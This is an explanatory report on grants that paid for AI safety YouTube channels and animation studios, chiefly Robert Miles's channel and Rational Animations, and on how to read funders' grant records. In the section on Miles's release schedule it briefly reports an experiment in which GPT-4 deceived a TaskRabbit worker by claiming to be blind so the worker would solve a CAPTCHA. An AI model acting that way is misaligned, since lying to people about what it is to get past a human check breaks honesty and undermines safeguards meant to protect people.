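# Grant funding of AI safety YouTube channels and animation studios

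## The funders, the channels and how to read a grant record

An AI safety explainer channel is a YouTube channel that explains to viewers without technical training how advanced AI systems might cause serious harm and what people could do to prevent it. The formats vary. Robert Miles, one of the first to do this work, talks to the camera about research problems. Rational Animations makes narrated cartoons. Kurzgesagt, a much larger channel and design studio, covers science in general, including AI. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, runs AI in Context, which makes long films with a presenter. Since 2019, a handful of philanthropic funders have paid for much of this output, because most of the channels cannot cover their costs with what YouTube and sponsors pay them.

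### Why advertising seldom covers the cost

Channels ordinarily earn money from YouTube, which passes on part of what advertisers pay to appear around a video, and from companies that pay creators directly to promote a product within it. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, gave his rates in the discussion under Marcus Abramovitch's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), which compares the cost and viewership of AI safety channels. Spartz wrote that advertising on long videos brings in roughly $3 to $10 per 1,000 views. His own 40-minute video earned about $7 per 1,000 and his 10-minute video about $4, because YouTube fits more advertisements into a longer video. He said sponsorships usually pay 5 to 10 times the advertising rate. He estimated that a video with a million views could bring its maker $30,000 to $70,000, with wide error bars, and that short vertical clips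 earn 10 to 100 times less per view from both sources.

Animation is expensive by comparison. Rational Animations told Abramovitch that its grants totaled $4,395,132, and a commenter guessed that each of its videos cost about $100,000. If that guess is about right, a video needs between 10 and 33 million views to cover its cost from advertising alone. At Spartz's estimate for sponsored videos, it needs between 1.4 and 3.3 million, provided the studio finds a sponsor for every video. Videos with presenters are not always cheaper. 80,000 Hours put the cost of AI in Context's first major video at $126,000, of which about $75,000 was staff time.

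Advertisers pay more to reach a wealthier or more specialised audience, but such audiences tend to be small. Michael Trazzi, who interviews researchers on his channel The Inside View, reported that advertisers paid an average of $14.80 per 1,000 playbacks there. A few channels earn substantial sums, including AI Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution, and Abramovitch expects the best content to support itself eventually. Most of the channels he looked at were not profitable and depended on donations.

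### Whose money it is and who decides

The largest video awards came from Open Philanthropy. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has continued to fund the vast majority of its giving, according to a note beside GiveWell's list of grants. Open Philanthropy directed over $650 million in grants in 2024 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Wikiwand's *Coefficient Giving*.

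Coefficient Giving's staff choose its grants, as its *Grantmaking Process* explains. A grant investigator identifies a candidate or takes up an application, typically spends one to three months on questions and research, and then writes the case for a manager and senior leadership to approve or refuse. Some senior staff can also make "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the standard approval. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to the university's scientists, puts the average grant at around $300,000, often spread over several years.

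The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made smaller grants. It was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and spent donations from individuals and larger funders. Its managers, most of whom had other jobs in the field, scored applications and voted on them. Between 2017 and 2026 the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Longterm Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)*, a secondary compilation, puts the median at $25,000, compared with $257,000 for Coefficient Giving. Grants of that size can pay one person for some months or a year, but would not keep an animation studio going.

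The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant recommendations for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and other donors. In its S-process, several recommenders state how much they value each additional dollar to each applicant, and a simulation turns their figures into awards, so there is no standard award size. SFF expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million across its 2026 programme, with announcements through the autumn. Some individual creators have also received money through Manifund, a platform on which a funder gives a budget to a regrantor, who makes grants on their own judgment.

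These funders overlap. In 2021 the LTFF received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF, and the LTFF's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy.

The LTFF's managers decided to close it in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh (2026) argued that other grantmakers had moved into the field since 2017 and that he and his colleagues had more valuable things to do. He also said that, for legal reasons, grants to individuals and grants for work close to policy advocacy took up disproportionate time and created risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Grants to video-makers without an organisation fall into the first group. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance was to go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

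That successor has a full-time team and expects most of its grants to be under $150,000. Its stated priorities are technical safety and governance, with field-building in support, and it is not yet clear whether it will fund video. Much of the LTFF's other money will pass through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that also runs on the S-process. *Lightcone Commons* (2026) projected a first round of $15 million to $25 million, including $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that other funders matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. The platform's organisers promised recommendations by 23 October 2026. Creators who could once apply to three separate funders may now have to seek Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money through the same platform.

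### The case for paying: capacity building

Open Philanthropy classed its video grants as capacity building, its category for grants meant to increase the number of people working on global catastrophic risks. It said its first two grants to Rational Animations, worth $285,000 together, came from a call for outreach projects that would enlarge the community of people motivated to reduce such risks. On this reasoning, a video is a recruiting tool because some viewers will take the problem seriously and read further, and a few of them will change careers.

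By this reasoning, ten thousand views among computer science students could be worth more to a capacity-building funder than a million among people who will never work on the subject. Success of this kind is hard to observe, since a career change may come years after the video and have several causes. Abramovitch met three people who told him that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, which is some evidence that videos can bring people into the field but doesn't show how often they do.

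Coefficient Giving's current call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, is broader. It covers projects that bring new people into the field or support those already there, and also projects that contribute to public discussion of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A video could contribute to that discussion without recruiting anyone.

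The call's category for resources, media and communications lists YouTube videos alongside documentaries, podcasts, books and newsletters. Coefficient Giving wants work that "informs and provides thoughtful evidence-based discussion", and accepts both teaching material with a definite goal and more casual pieces. A project may do something new or bring a well-covered subject to a new audience. The hypothetical examples include a documentary series with thoughtful arguments on both sides about misalignment, the possibility that powerful AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. The organisation also suggests an online group for creators and science communicators.

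UC Santa Cruz was still circulating the call in March 2026 as open until further notice, so video-makers could apply through it. Coefficient Giving had closed its separate call on AI governance on 25 January 2026 to put more staff time into finding projects itself, according to a copy of the notice at Granted AI.

### How to read a grant record

A grant record is a funder's public entry for a grant, listing the recipient, amount, date and purpose. Several features of these records make it unsafe to treat the sum of a channel's recorded grants as its income.

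The amount in a grant record is usually a recommendation. Coefficient Giving generally recommends grants to a related grantmaking entity or to an outside partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which carries out legal checks and then pays. In practice, over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving has conditionally approved ultimately received funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives stronger warnings. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says that some recommendations may never become grants, that others may be added later, and that details such as the purpose may change.

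Some awards are contracts under which the funder hires a studio to produce something. Open Philanthropy's two awards to Kurzgesagt in December 2021 and March 2022 were both contracts. Open Philanthropy says on the page for the second that it typically does not publish pages for contractor agreements, so other video contracts could exist without any public record.

An award date marks the start of a commitment that may run for years. Should We Studio, an animation company, received $2,320,000 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Should We Studio — Video Production*, an average of $1,160,000 a year. European studios often receive euros, which the funder converts to dollars at a particular day's exchange rate. The first Kurzgesagt contract was for €2,413,800. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* gives this as $2,649,936, but an older copy of the page gives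 $2,855,224. Because the dollar figures differ by more than $200,000 for the same euro sum, it is better to compare awards to the same studio in euros.

Funders also revise amounts after publication. Open Philanthropy's *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs* listed a 2024 award to Rational Animations at €2,740,000, but Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* lists half that, €1,370,000, after an update in January 2025. The LTFF has made similar corrections to grants in other fields. In the LTFF's *July 2021* report, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues listed $572,000 for a forecasting tournament and later cut it to $200,000 because another donor had covered the rest. They also listed $10,000 for a competition whose organiser never took the money.

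The same dollar can appear twice in grant records, once when Tallinn gives to the LTFF and again when the LTFF gives to a creator. Funders also sometimes share a cost after a grant has been made. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) reports that the LTFF awarded $200,000 to a Cambridge AI laboratory in 2021 on the understanding that it would get back up to $120,000 if SFF funded the same work.

Coefficient Giving publishes the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months, but it groups some together and in rare cases withholds one to protect the grantee's safety, privacy or effectiveness. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, it wrote summary pages for most grants only from 2012 to mid-2025. For later grants, a reader may find the amount but little about why the grant was made.

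The LTFF cut back its public reporting earlier. Until 2021 its managers published long reports on their grants, including their doubts, though even then they could make a grant anonymously or refer an applicant to a private donor who required no public report. In the July 2021 report, Bergal and colleagues announced that public reports had become optional for grantees. EA Funds later moved to a database of short entries because the reports had been slow to appear and had taken time managers could have spent evaluating applications. *EA Funds has a public grants database* describes entries that give the fund, the grantee, the amount and a summary of the project, but not the managers' reasoning.

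Abramovitch's estimate of Rational Animations' funding shows how much can be missed. He found $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022. He then added about 10% for donors he might have overlooked, which brought the total to roughly $3.5 million. The studio's own figure was about $900,000 higher.

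The table lists each case and the first support it received from its main funder. Open Philanthropy's second award to Should We Studio, in 2023, was an "exit grant", according to Longterm Wiki's *Should We Studio — Video Production (2023)*.

| Channel | Main funder | First grant | Type of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles | LTFF | 2019, about $40,000 | Stipend to an individual |
| Rational Animations | Open Philanthropy | Two grants, $285,000 together | Grants for animation costs |
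| Kurzgesagt | Open Philanthropy | December 2021, €2,413,800 over two years | Contract for videos and translation |
| Should We Studio | Open Philanthropy | January 2022, $2,320,000 over two years | Grant for animated videos |
| AI in Context | 80,000 Hours | None of its own | Staff and production costs within the charity's budget |
| Individual creators | SFF; regrantors on Manifund | Varies by creator | Grants for particular projects or periods of work |

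## Robert Miles: yearly stipends from the Long-Term Future Fund

Robert Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham and made his first videos as a guest on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing. According to the podcast Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show, he came to take AI safety seriously by reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI. He later set up his own channel to explain research in the field and kept appearing on Computerphile. In September 2025, Michael Trazzi wrote in the discussion under *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* that Miles had been the only person making talking-head videos devoted to AI safety for about eight years, which would date the start to around 2017.

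Miles paid for the early videos himself. In the same discussion, he said he thought he began asking for money in 2018, and recalled asking for only about $40,000 for a year. His memory fits the LTFF's reports. He first applied to the fund for a joint project with RAISE, a group developing an online course in AI safety, and received his first grant in the following round.

### The grants

The LTFF made four grants to Miles, totalling $302,575. The first was $39,000 for "producing video content on AI alignment". The fund gives the payout date as 21 March 2019, while Longterm Wiki dates the grant to April, the month of the fund's report. In September 2020 the fund paid $60,000 for more videos and for communication and media support to AI safety organisations. It gave Miles $82,000 in January 2022 and $121,575 in July 2023. The 2023 grant was a year's salary to make videos and podcasts and to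 build a community to help newcomers get involved.

Miles remembered his first request as covering a year, but the grants came 16 to 18 months apart. Spread over the months until the next grant, the $39,000 comes to about $2,200 a month, the $60,000 to $3,750, and the $82,000 to about $4,600. He must have stretched the money or had other income for part of the time.

Miles also received money from viewers through Patreon, a site where supporters pay a creator regularly. In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, he thanked both the Long-Term Future Fund and his Patreon supporters, and said that YouTube was not a source of income for him. About a hundred of his Patreon supporters had joined his online community by then, so he had at least that many. He did not say how much they gave.

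Miles hadn't kept close track of his grants. When Abramovitch put the cost of his work at $1 million, Miles objected that his funding could not have been that high and asked an AI search tool for the total. The answer was about $300,000, less than he had expected. He concluded that he was "not good at asking for money" and should have been spending more. Abramovitch had found roughly the same sum in LTFF grants and reached $1 million by assuming ten years of work at $100,000 a year. One commenter explained the difference as an allowance for the income Miles gave up while supporting himself.

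Both totals match the four grants, so the fund probably made no other public grant to him before September 2025. Private grants are harder to rule out. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that 52 of the LTFF's grantees over the previous 16 months, who received $1.41 million in total, had asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants.

A year's salary paid in July 2023 would have run out in the summer of 2024 if Miles spent it at the intended rate. But *Focus*, a 2025 recommendation to donors, rated his need for funding as low. A reply to it said that, as far as its writer knew, he did not urgently need money but would have to reapply soon. This suggests he still had grant money in 2025, perhaps because he had again made it last. Because of the decision to close the LTFF in 2026, any later application has to go to another funder.

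### How the stipend grew

The fund tripled Miles's stipend in four years, partly because its managers became more willing to pay people what they could earn elsewhere. In the *April 2023* report, fund manager Oliver Habryka wrote that his rule of thumb was to set stipends 30% below what the person would earn in industry. He wanted to avoid losing capable people to companies without attracting applicants who mainly wanted easy money. He also thought self-employed people should receive 20% to 40% more, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration that an employer would otherwise handle.

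Habryka gave this rule while explaining an alignment researcher's grant, and Miles's grant may have been calculated differently. If the rule applied and the whole $121,575 was pay, the equivalent industry salary would be roughly $124,000 to $145,000. By the same rule, $39,000 in 2019 was far below what a computer science graduate with Miles's experience could probably have earned. A reader of the 2019 announcement called that grant a bit of a steal.

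Competition for the money was also increasing. Bergal and colleagues report that the fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023. They calculated that 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022 would have fallen short of the higher standard the fund adopted at the end of that year, when less money was available. By 3 July 2023 the fund had $992,871 in reserve and had put on hold about the weakest 40% of the grants that met its standard. The grant to Miles that month equaled about an eighth of that reserve.

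*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reported that the fund accepted 19.3% of applications in the following period and paid out 141 grants worth $5.36 million. The average grant was about $38,000, and Miles received more than three times that. The managers evidently still thought well of his work.

Some of this money came indirectly from Open Philanthropy, which provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022. Miles's channel therefore probably drew on the same source as the large animation studios, although on a much smaller scale.

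### Habryka's reasons and doubts

Habryka wrote the public explanations for the first two grants. In the 2019 round, the manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote it up, so his account gives the view of its strongest supporter. He was "pretty confident" about Miles but recorded doubts about several other grants in the same round, including a $10,000 award that was the recommendation he had least confidence in.

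The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report quotes three aims from Miles's application. He wanted to show intelligent, technically minded young people that AI safety was a real and growing field, full of hard open problems, and that it was hiring. He wanted to give people in the field good explanations to share, instead of explaining the ideas themselves or sending technical documents that nobody would read. He also hoped that preparing the videos would push him to study papers and textbooks and eventually become a technical researcher.

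Miles seems to have set aside the third aim in favour of the other two. In another podcast interview, Machine Ethics' *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*, he called himself a science communicator or populariser and said he spent most of his time on the YouTube channel.

Habryka's main argument was that many people were writing about the long-term future, but Miles was the only one he knew who had put serious effort into getting better at video. He considered video a valuable way to explain ideas, and cited the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown and Khan Academy, which publishes free lessons, as successful examples. He described Miles as the first skilled person in the field to work on video full time, which also made him useful to other organisations that wanted videos of their own.

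Habryka then cited view counts. Videos on Miles's own channel averaged about 20,000 views, and those on Computerphile often passed 100,000, even on specialised subjects such as logical uncertainty and corrigibility. Logical uncertainty concerns how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical claims. Corrigibility, a term Miles coined, is the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off.

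Habryka cared at least as much about how Miles treated the subject. Miles presented alignment as a technical problem largely within computer science, and avoided dividing researchers into good and bad camps. Miles also asked researchers at organisations such as the AI company DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) which concepts needed better explanations. Habryka thought the videos were engaging but still accurate, and that Miles was trying to interest future researchers rather than reach the largest possible audience.

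His reservation in 2019 was about RAISE, because he was sceptical of the course it was developing. He thought Miles would do better to make his own videos and help other organisations with theirs, but left the choice to Miles. Grants in that round required only that recipients spend the money on the project they had applied for, broadly understood, and meet the legal requirements, so Miles had no quota of videos.

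One reader of the announcement asked why the fund's managers or MIRI could not make such videos themselves, quickly and for much less money. Others replied that good scripts are hard to write, that few people can hold viewers' attention on camera, and that Miles already had an audience that would take a newcomer years to build. The reply is persuasive at $39,000, because an organisation that hired someone for the job would have had to pay at least that much in salary and then wait for an audience to form.

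In the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report, Habryka treated the second grant as mostly a renewal and noted that average views on Miles's videos appeared to have risen fivefold and usually exceeded 100,000. Part of that increase may reflect the age of the videos, since older videos continue to collect views. The $60,000 grant was the third-largest of twelve in that round, behind two of $75,000 to research organisations.

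Habryka also wrote that he would not be surprised if more than 15% of the people introduced to AI alignment in the previous year had discovered it through Miles's channel. He said he was very uncertain about how much engagement the views represented. The figure was an informed guess, and he offered no survey to support it.

He thought the grant could do harm by making the field grow rapidly, which might make it harder to coordinate, help bad ideas spread, or bring in too many people without the background or talent to contribute much. He put the chance that growth was harmful at that time at at least 5%, but he trusted Miles to notice if outreach was doing more harm than good and to change course.

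That is a lot to ask of someone whose income and reputation depend on outreach. The doubt also applies to any successful recruitment video, so it is little help to a funder choosing between creators. It does help explain why Habryka put so much weight on accuracy and temperament when he could already point to strong view counts.

### Podcasts, media support and Stampy

The stipends also supported a good deal of work outside the channel. Miles ran the Alignment Newsletter Podcast, an audio version of a weekly newsletter by the researcher Rohin Shah and others that summarised recent work on AI safety. The podcast suited people who already followed the research, while he aimed the YouTube channel more at the general public. He also helped research organisations, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, explain their work. The 2020 grant explicitly covered this help.

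By 2021 Miles was dissatisfied with what his videos led viewers to do. He told Clearer Thinking that many enjoyed the videos and would have liked to do more, but saw no obvious next step and went on with their lives, perhaps with something new to talk about at dinner parties. This was a serious weakness for a grant meant to bring people into a field. Miles responded by starting a server on Discord, a group chat service, where viewers could discuss the subject and recommend reading. He opened it only to Patreon supporters at first, to keep the standard of conversation high as it grew. Some members soon split off to start projects together.

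Members of the server also helped answer viewers' questions, since there were far more under the videos than Miles had time to answer well. He built a bot called Stampy, named after a stamp-collecting machine in an old Computerphile video. Every few hours, Stampy posted a question from the YouTube comments to the server. Members discussed it, one of them drafted an answer, and others could approve the draft by adding a stamp to it. Once a draft had enough stamps, Stampy posted it on YouTube as a reply.

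A stamp counted for more if it came from a member with a high score, and a member's score depended on the stamps that other people had given to their answers. Each score depended on other scores, as in PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages by the links between them. Miles's program calculated all the scores at once by solving a system of linear equations. He fixed his own score at one, which tied the system to his judgment of a good answer. The method let volunteers reply semi-officially without Miles checking every reply.

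The volunteer community behind Stampy also produced AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI safety and grew up around Miles's videos. Miles is its project owner but mostly advises, according to the reply under *Focus*. Its writers have helped him with some scripts, though that is not their main work. The site had a funding crunch around 2025 and several of its staff came off the payroll, though Miles had no urgent need of money at the time.

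The LTFF recognised this side of his work only gradually. It paid for video content in 2019 and for videos and media support in 2020, and by 2023 the stated purpose included podcasts and the community. Dividing the whole $302,575 by the number of videos on his channel therefore does not give their cost. A commenter made the same point to Abramovitch, noting that Miles had started or supported several other projects to build the field.

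### A sporadic release schedule

Miles told Greenberg in 2021 that he ran the channel "pretty poorly" and released videos very sporadically, which he put down to perfectionism. He wanted any video he made to be the best one available on its subject, and he saw no reason to make one if he would recommend somebody else's instead. He sometimes threw out a video partway through making it.

At least one gap between videos lasted about a year. In his next video, Miles reviewed what had happened in AI since the previous one, including OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. He described an experiment in which GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and, when the worker asked if it was a robot, said it was blind. He also covered prominent researchers' efforts to slow AI development.

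Miles sometimes kept making videos elsewhere during gaps on his own channel. Lethal Intelligence's *Curb your AI safety* mentions a Computerphile video from early 2023, made within days of GPT-4's release, in which he said he feared an arms race between AI developers.

Miles credited the grants and Patreon with making this way of working possible. He argued that an advertising business rewards whatever attracts the most viewers, and that YouTube gives much more weight to very regular uploads than to quality. He compared himself to a public broadcaster, which can make better documentaries than a commercial news channel because it does not have to maximise its audience. He also thought people overestimate how much a creator has to simplify. Some of his technical videos had close to a million views by then, which surprised Greenberg.

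The same freedom removed one of the usual pressures to finish videos. A creator who lives on advertising loses income during a year without a video, but Miles could keep drawing on a grant with no deadlines. At renewal, the LTFF's managers could review his work and refuse to fund him again. They renewed three times, each time for more money. Judging by Habryka's explanations, they were paying for a small number of accurate videos, so an irregular schedule would not have troubled them much.

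### How much people watched

In September 2025 Miles reported that people had spent 773,130 hours (46.4 million minutes) watching his channel. Abramovitch had estimated 31.6 million minutes by multiplying each video's views by its length and assuming that viewers watched a third of it on average. If Miles's figure is right, they watched almost half on average. That is high compared with the other creators in the discussion, such as Drew Spartz, who put his viewers' average at 30% to 35%.

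Miles pointed out that the estimate also left out Computerphile, where people had spent most of their time watching him. He asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to adapt Abramovitch's program to a list of his Computerphile videos, excluding some that were not really about AI. This gave 97.3 million minutes, bringing his total to 143.7 million. The Computerphile figure is less reliable than the one for his own channel because it uses the same assumption that people watch a third of each video. If Computerphile's viewers watch as much of each video as those on Miles's channel, the estimate is about a third too low.

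It is less clear how much of this viewing the grants paid for. Miles excluded his earliest Computerphile videos because he had made them before anyone funded him, which reduced the total to 121.2 million minutes. That total still includes everything on his own channel, some of which he paid for himself. Some of the credit also belongs to Computerphile, where his videos in 2019 often had five times as many views as those on his own channel. This suggests that many people found him through the audience Computerphile already had. Miles argued that omitting Computerphile and inflating the cost had together understated his cost-effectiveness more than twelvefold.

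### Evidence that viewers entered the field

The LTFF wanted future researchers, and minutes watched do not measure whether it got them. The best evidence comes from Abramovitch, who asked about 50 people while preparing his comparison to name their favourite AI safety creator or the ones they watched. He wrote that every one of them mentioned Miles first, which surprised him because Miles's view counts were not especially high. The three people who credited their careers to Miles came up in these conversations, although Abramovitch wrote more cautiously in the article that the videos were "at least partially" responsible.

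The sample was small and informal. Abramovitch messaged four acquaintances who worked in AI safety and questioned about 46 other people around Mox, a venue in San Francisco, and at a regular social event called Taco Tuesday. He acknowledged that this biased the answers towards San Francisco and people interested in AI safety. Nobody surveyed a comparable group of people who had watched the videos but not acted on them.

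Trazzi raised a different objection, that people would naturally think of Miles first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and one of the few to show his face. Rational Animations is made by a team and has no presenter to remember. Trazzi also questioned whether Miles's fame within AI safety showed that his viewers were unusually valuable, since everyone in the field could have heard of him even if most of his audience had no interest in working on it.

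Abramovitch answered that many of Miles's viewers came from Computerphile, whose audience he described as largely young people who enjoy science and technical problems. Miles had named the same group in his 2019 application. Spartz, who competes with Miles for viewers, agreed that a large share of people in AI safety say Miles introduced them to the field, but he gave no figures either.

Miles argues that such evidence understates the influence of video. In the interview with Clearer Thinking, he said that people tend to name the most prestigious source they can get away with, so someone who learned an idea from a YouTube video may instead cite the book or paper it came from. The effect is probably weaker among people who work in AI safety and know Miles personally or by reputation, since they have little reason to be embarrassed to name him.

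Miles quite likely brought some people into AI safety. If three of them would not have entered the field otherwise, that would be a respectable return on $302,575, which is about what it would cost to fund three researchers for a year on stipends like his. But people drawn to hard technical problems might well have found the field by another route, particularly after 2022, when AI was constantly in the news. The case for his influence is strongest for the earlier years, when almost no one else was covering AI safety on YouTube and he was living on the smallest of the four grants or no grant.

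## Rational Animations: building an animation studio on grants

Rational Animations is both a YouTube channel and the studio that makes its cartoons. Robert Miles became its narrator, but the studio needed much more money than he did because it has to pay artists for months before it has anything to publish. By September 2025, the studio had received more than fourteen times as much in grants as Miles got from the Long-Term Future Fund.

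### Two people and a $30,000 grant

The founder, who posts online under the name Writer, started the channel with his girlfriend in February 2021. In an introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that she did the animation and graphics while he did everything else, including scripts, narration and advertising. He wanted to make videos about rationality (methods for reasoning and deciding better) and effective altruism (a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time), and did not mention AI.

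He described the first three animated videos as trials. They covered Bitcoin, the halo effect (the tendency to assume that attractive people have other good qualities) and the planning fallacy (the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take).

He put them on an account he already had, which dates from September 2011 according to vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025). It held videos from his teens, including one of an artificial neuron he had built in Minecraft at 17. Some readers of his post thought the old videos looked confusing or unprofessional next to the new ones. He defended the old videos warmly, partly because most of his audience still came from them. The channel's lifetime views therefore include views of videos that no grant funded.

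The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund made the first known grant, of $30,000, in April 2021. Like the LTFF, this fund is part of EA Funds, but it focuses on building the effective altruism community. Writer planned to spend the money on the animator's equipment, six months of her salary, a new narrator and possibly advertising. He had already tried YouTube's own advertisements and found them disappointing.

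Fund manager Buck Shlegeris explained the decision in EA Funds' report on the round. He thought Miles's videos were valuable because they introduced people to AI safety, drew in people who already knew a little, and helped those in the field keep up with recent work. He considered Rational Animations "nowhere near" as good, but likely enough to improve that its founders should spend some time trying. They seemed dedicated, understood the ideas and wanted feedback, which made him less worried that they would publish something harmful. They also had a possible connection to someone who could advise them on succeeding on YouTube.

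Shlegeris thought the channel would most likely never produce much strong content, but he reasoned that even then its founders would learn skills that other projects could use. He intended to judge any renewal application mainly on quality, not views or subscribers. In the same report he argued for giving away books, because someone who finishes a book has spent more time thinking about the ideas than someone who watches a video. The $30,000 grant was small enough for him to back video without being convinced that it was the best medium.

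One reader of Writer's introduction warned that outreach to a large audience is hard to reverse, because a flawed message can circulate for years, and urged him to have other people review his scripts. Another feared that publicly linking effective altruism with rationality would make enemies for both.

Writer worried that success would flood the movement's discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, with newcomers. He promised never to urge viewers to join either site, and said he would stop linking directly to them if the channel became big. He said that if it succeeded, he would organise charity fundraisers instead.

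This reluctance was somewhat at odds with Open Philanthropy's first grants, which came next and were meant to enlarge the community of people working to reduce catastrophic risks. A video can help do that without sending anyone to a forum, but only if interested viewers find another way to get involved, and Miles had found that many of his viewers did not.

### Open Philanthropy and FTX

Open Philanthropy made those two grants, totalling $285,000, in November 2021. The Infrastructure Fund didn't support the channel in its next published round, and was unlikely to do so again. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) announced in *May-August 2021* that by default the fund would no longer support organisations that already had Open Philanthropy grants and planned to apply for more. They were concerned that a grantee with money from both sources might receive more in total than Open Philanthropy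 had chosen to give, and that the two funders would duplicate each other's work. The rule made sense for the fund, but it meant that a young studio with an Open Philanthropy grant would, by default, lose access to the smaller funder if it planned to seek more from the larger one.

For a while the studio did find another large donor. In 2022 it applied to the FTX Future Fund. Writer said in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that the fund had promised to contact him by 20 April but had not, and that it had not answered a reminder he had sent eight days earlier. He later confirmed that the fund had replied by email.

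The Future Fund gave the studio $400,000, according to *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers*, the version of Abramovitch's comparison that Manifund published in its newsletter. That was more than the channel's two earlier funders had given combined.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Neither Abramovitch nor Writer says when the studio received the $400,000 or whether it had to return any of it. In another comment, written while he was looking for contractors, Writer said the studio had funding "until at least ~ March". The comment is undated, but he refers to a script contest that probably opened in the second half of 2022, so he most likely meant March 2023.

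Open Philanthropy awarded the studio $1,000,000 that May, three and a half times its first two grants combined. If Writer's estimate was accurate and no one else provided funding, the studio may have nearly run out of money before the grant arrived.

The published reasons for these awards are brief. Open Philanthropy used the same words each time, saying the money was for animation costs for YouTube videos about AI and AI risk, and about rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology. Good Ventures repeats this wording in its record of the 2023 grant. Neither funder says in these entries what it thought of the videos it had already paid for. Shlegeris publicly explained his $30,000 grant in more detail than Open Philanthropy explained awards worth more than ninety times as much.

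### The grant that fell by half

In February 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended its largest award to the studio, €2,740,000 (about $2,980,355) over two years. In January 2025, it halved the award, which Good Ventures now lists as €1,370,000 (about $1,495,355). The term and purpose did not change, and the entry gives no reason for the reduction.

The dollar figure fell by exactly $1,485,000, slightly less than half, so the €1,370,000 taken away had been converted at about $1.084 to the euro and the remaining €1,370,000 at about $1.092. The different rates suggest that Open Philanthropy recorded the award in two equal parts and later removed one. Equal parts would fit a two-year grant paid yearly, although neither entry mentions instalments.

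A third-party list of grants shows the award changing again in October 2025, to €1,379,162 ($1,505,355). Good Ventures' entry does not include this change. If the figure is right, the award rose by exactly $10,000, which makes almost no difference to the studio's finances.

The cut reduced the 2024 grant from about $124,000 a month, as first announced, to about $62,000. The $1,000,000 awarded in May 2023 had worked out at about $111,000 a month until the next award. If the studio had hired people based on the original 2024 figure, it would have had to replace the money or reduce its spending in the second year.

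### Accounting for $4.4 million

The studio's own total of $4,395,132 is much larger than the combined awards from identifiable funders. The table uses the January 2025 figure for the revised grant.

| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund | $30,000 |
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy, two grants | $285,000 |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund, as Abramovitch reports | $400,000 |
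| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 |
| February 2024 | Open Philanthropy, as revised | $1,495,355 |
| Unknown | Other donors | About $1,185,000 |
| **Total** | **As the studio confirmed in September 2025** | **$4,395,132** |

By this count, Open Philanthropy provided about 63% of the total, and donors not named in these records provided about 27%. Abramovitch allowed only about 10% for donors he might have missed.

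Unnamed donors are a more likely explanation than the studio having counted the 2024 grant at its original value, because Abramovitch wrote that the studio had "received" the grants in its total. Counting the original value would bring Open Philanthropy's awards to $4,265,355 and leave only about $130,000 for everyone else, less than a third of the reported FTX grant. The studio would then have to have received only a small part of the FTX money, or left out what it returned. It would also have to have counted a large sum that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn eight months before.

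### From one animator to a team of forty

One person animated all the channel's videos until the second half of 2022, including those made in the months after Open Philanthropy's first grants. The studio then hired nine animators at once and had enough money to also commission outside studios. Writer promised that the new team's videos would be much better than anything the channel had published. By April 2025, the channel's description, as quoted by vidIQ, mentioned a fully remote, international team of about 40 artists, writers and "tech dorks".

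If the studio had spent all of the revised 2024 grant on pay, each of the 40 team members would have received about $1,560 a month on average. A remote team can hire in countries where wages are low, and some of the 40 may have worked part time. Even so, the studio probably depended on other income by then, which is further reason to think that the unnamed donors exist.

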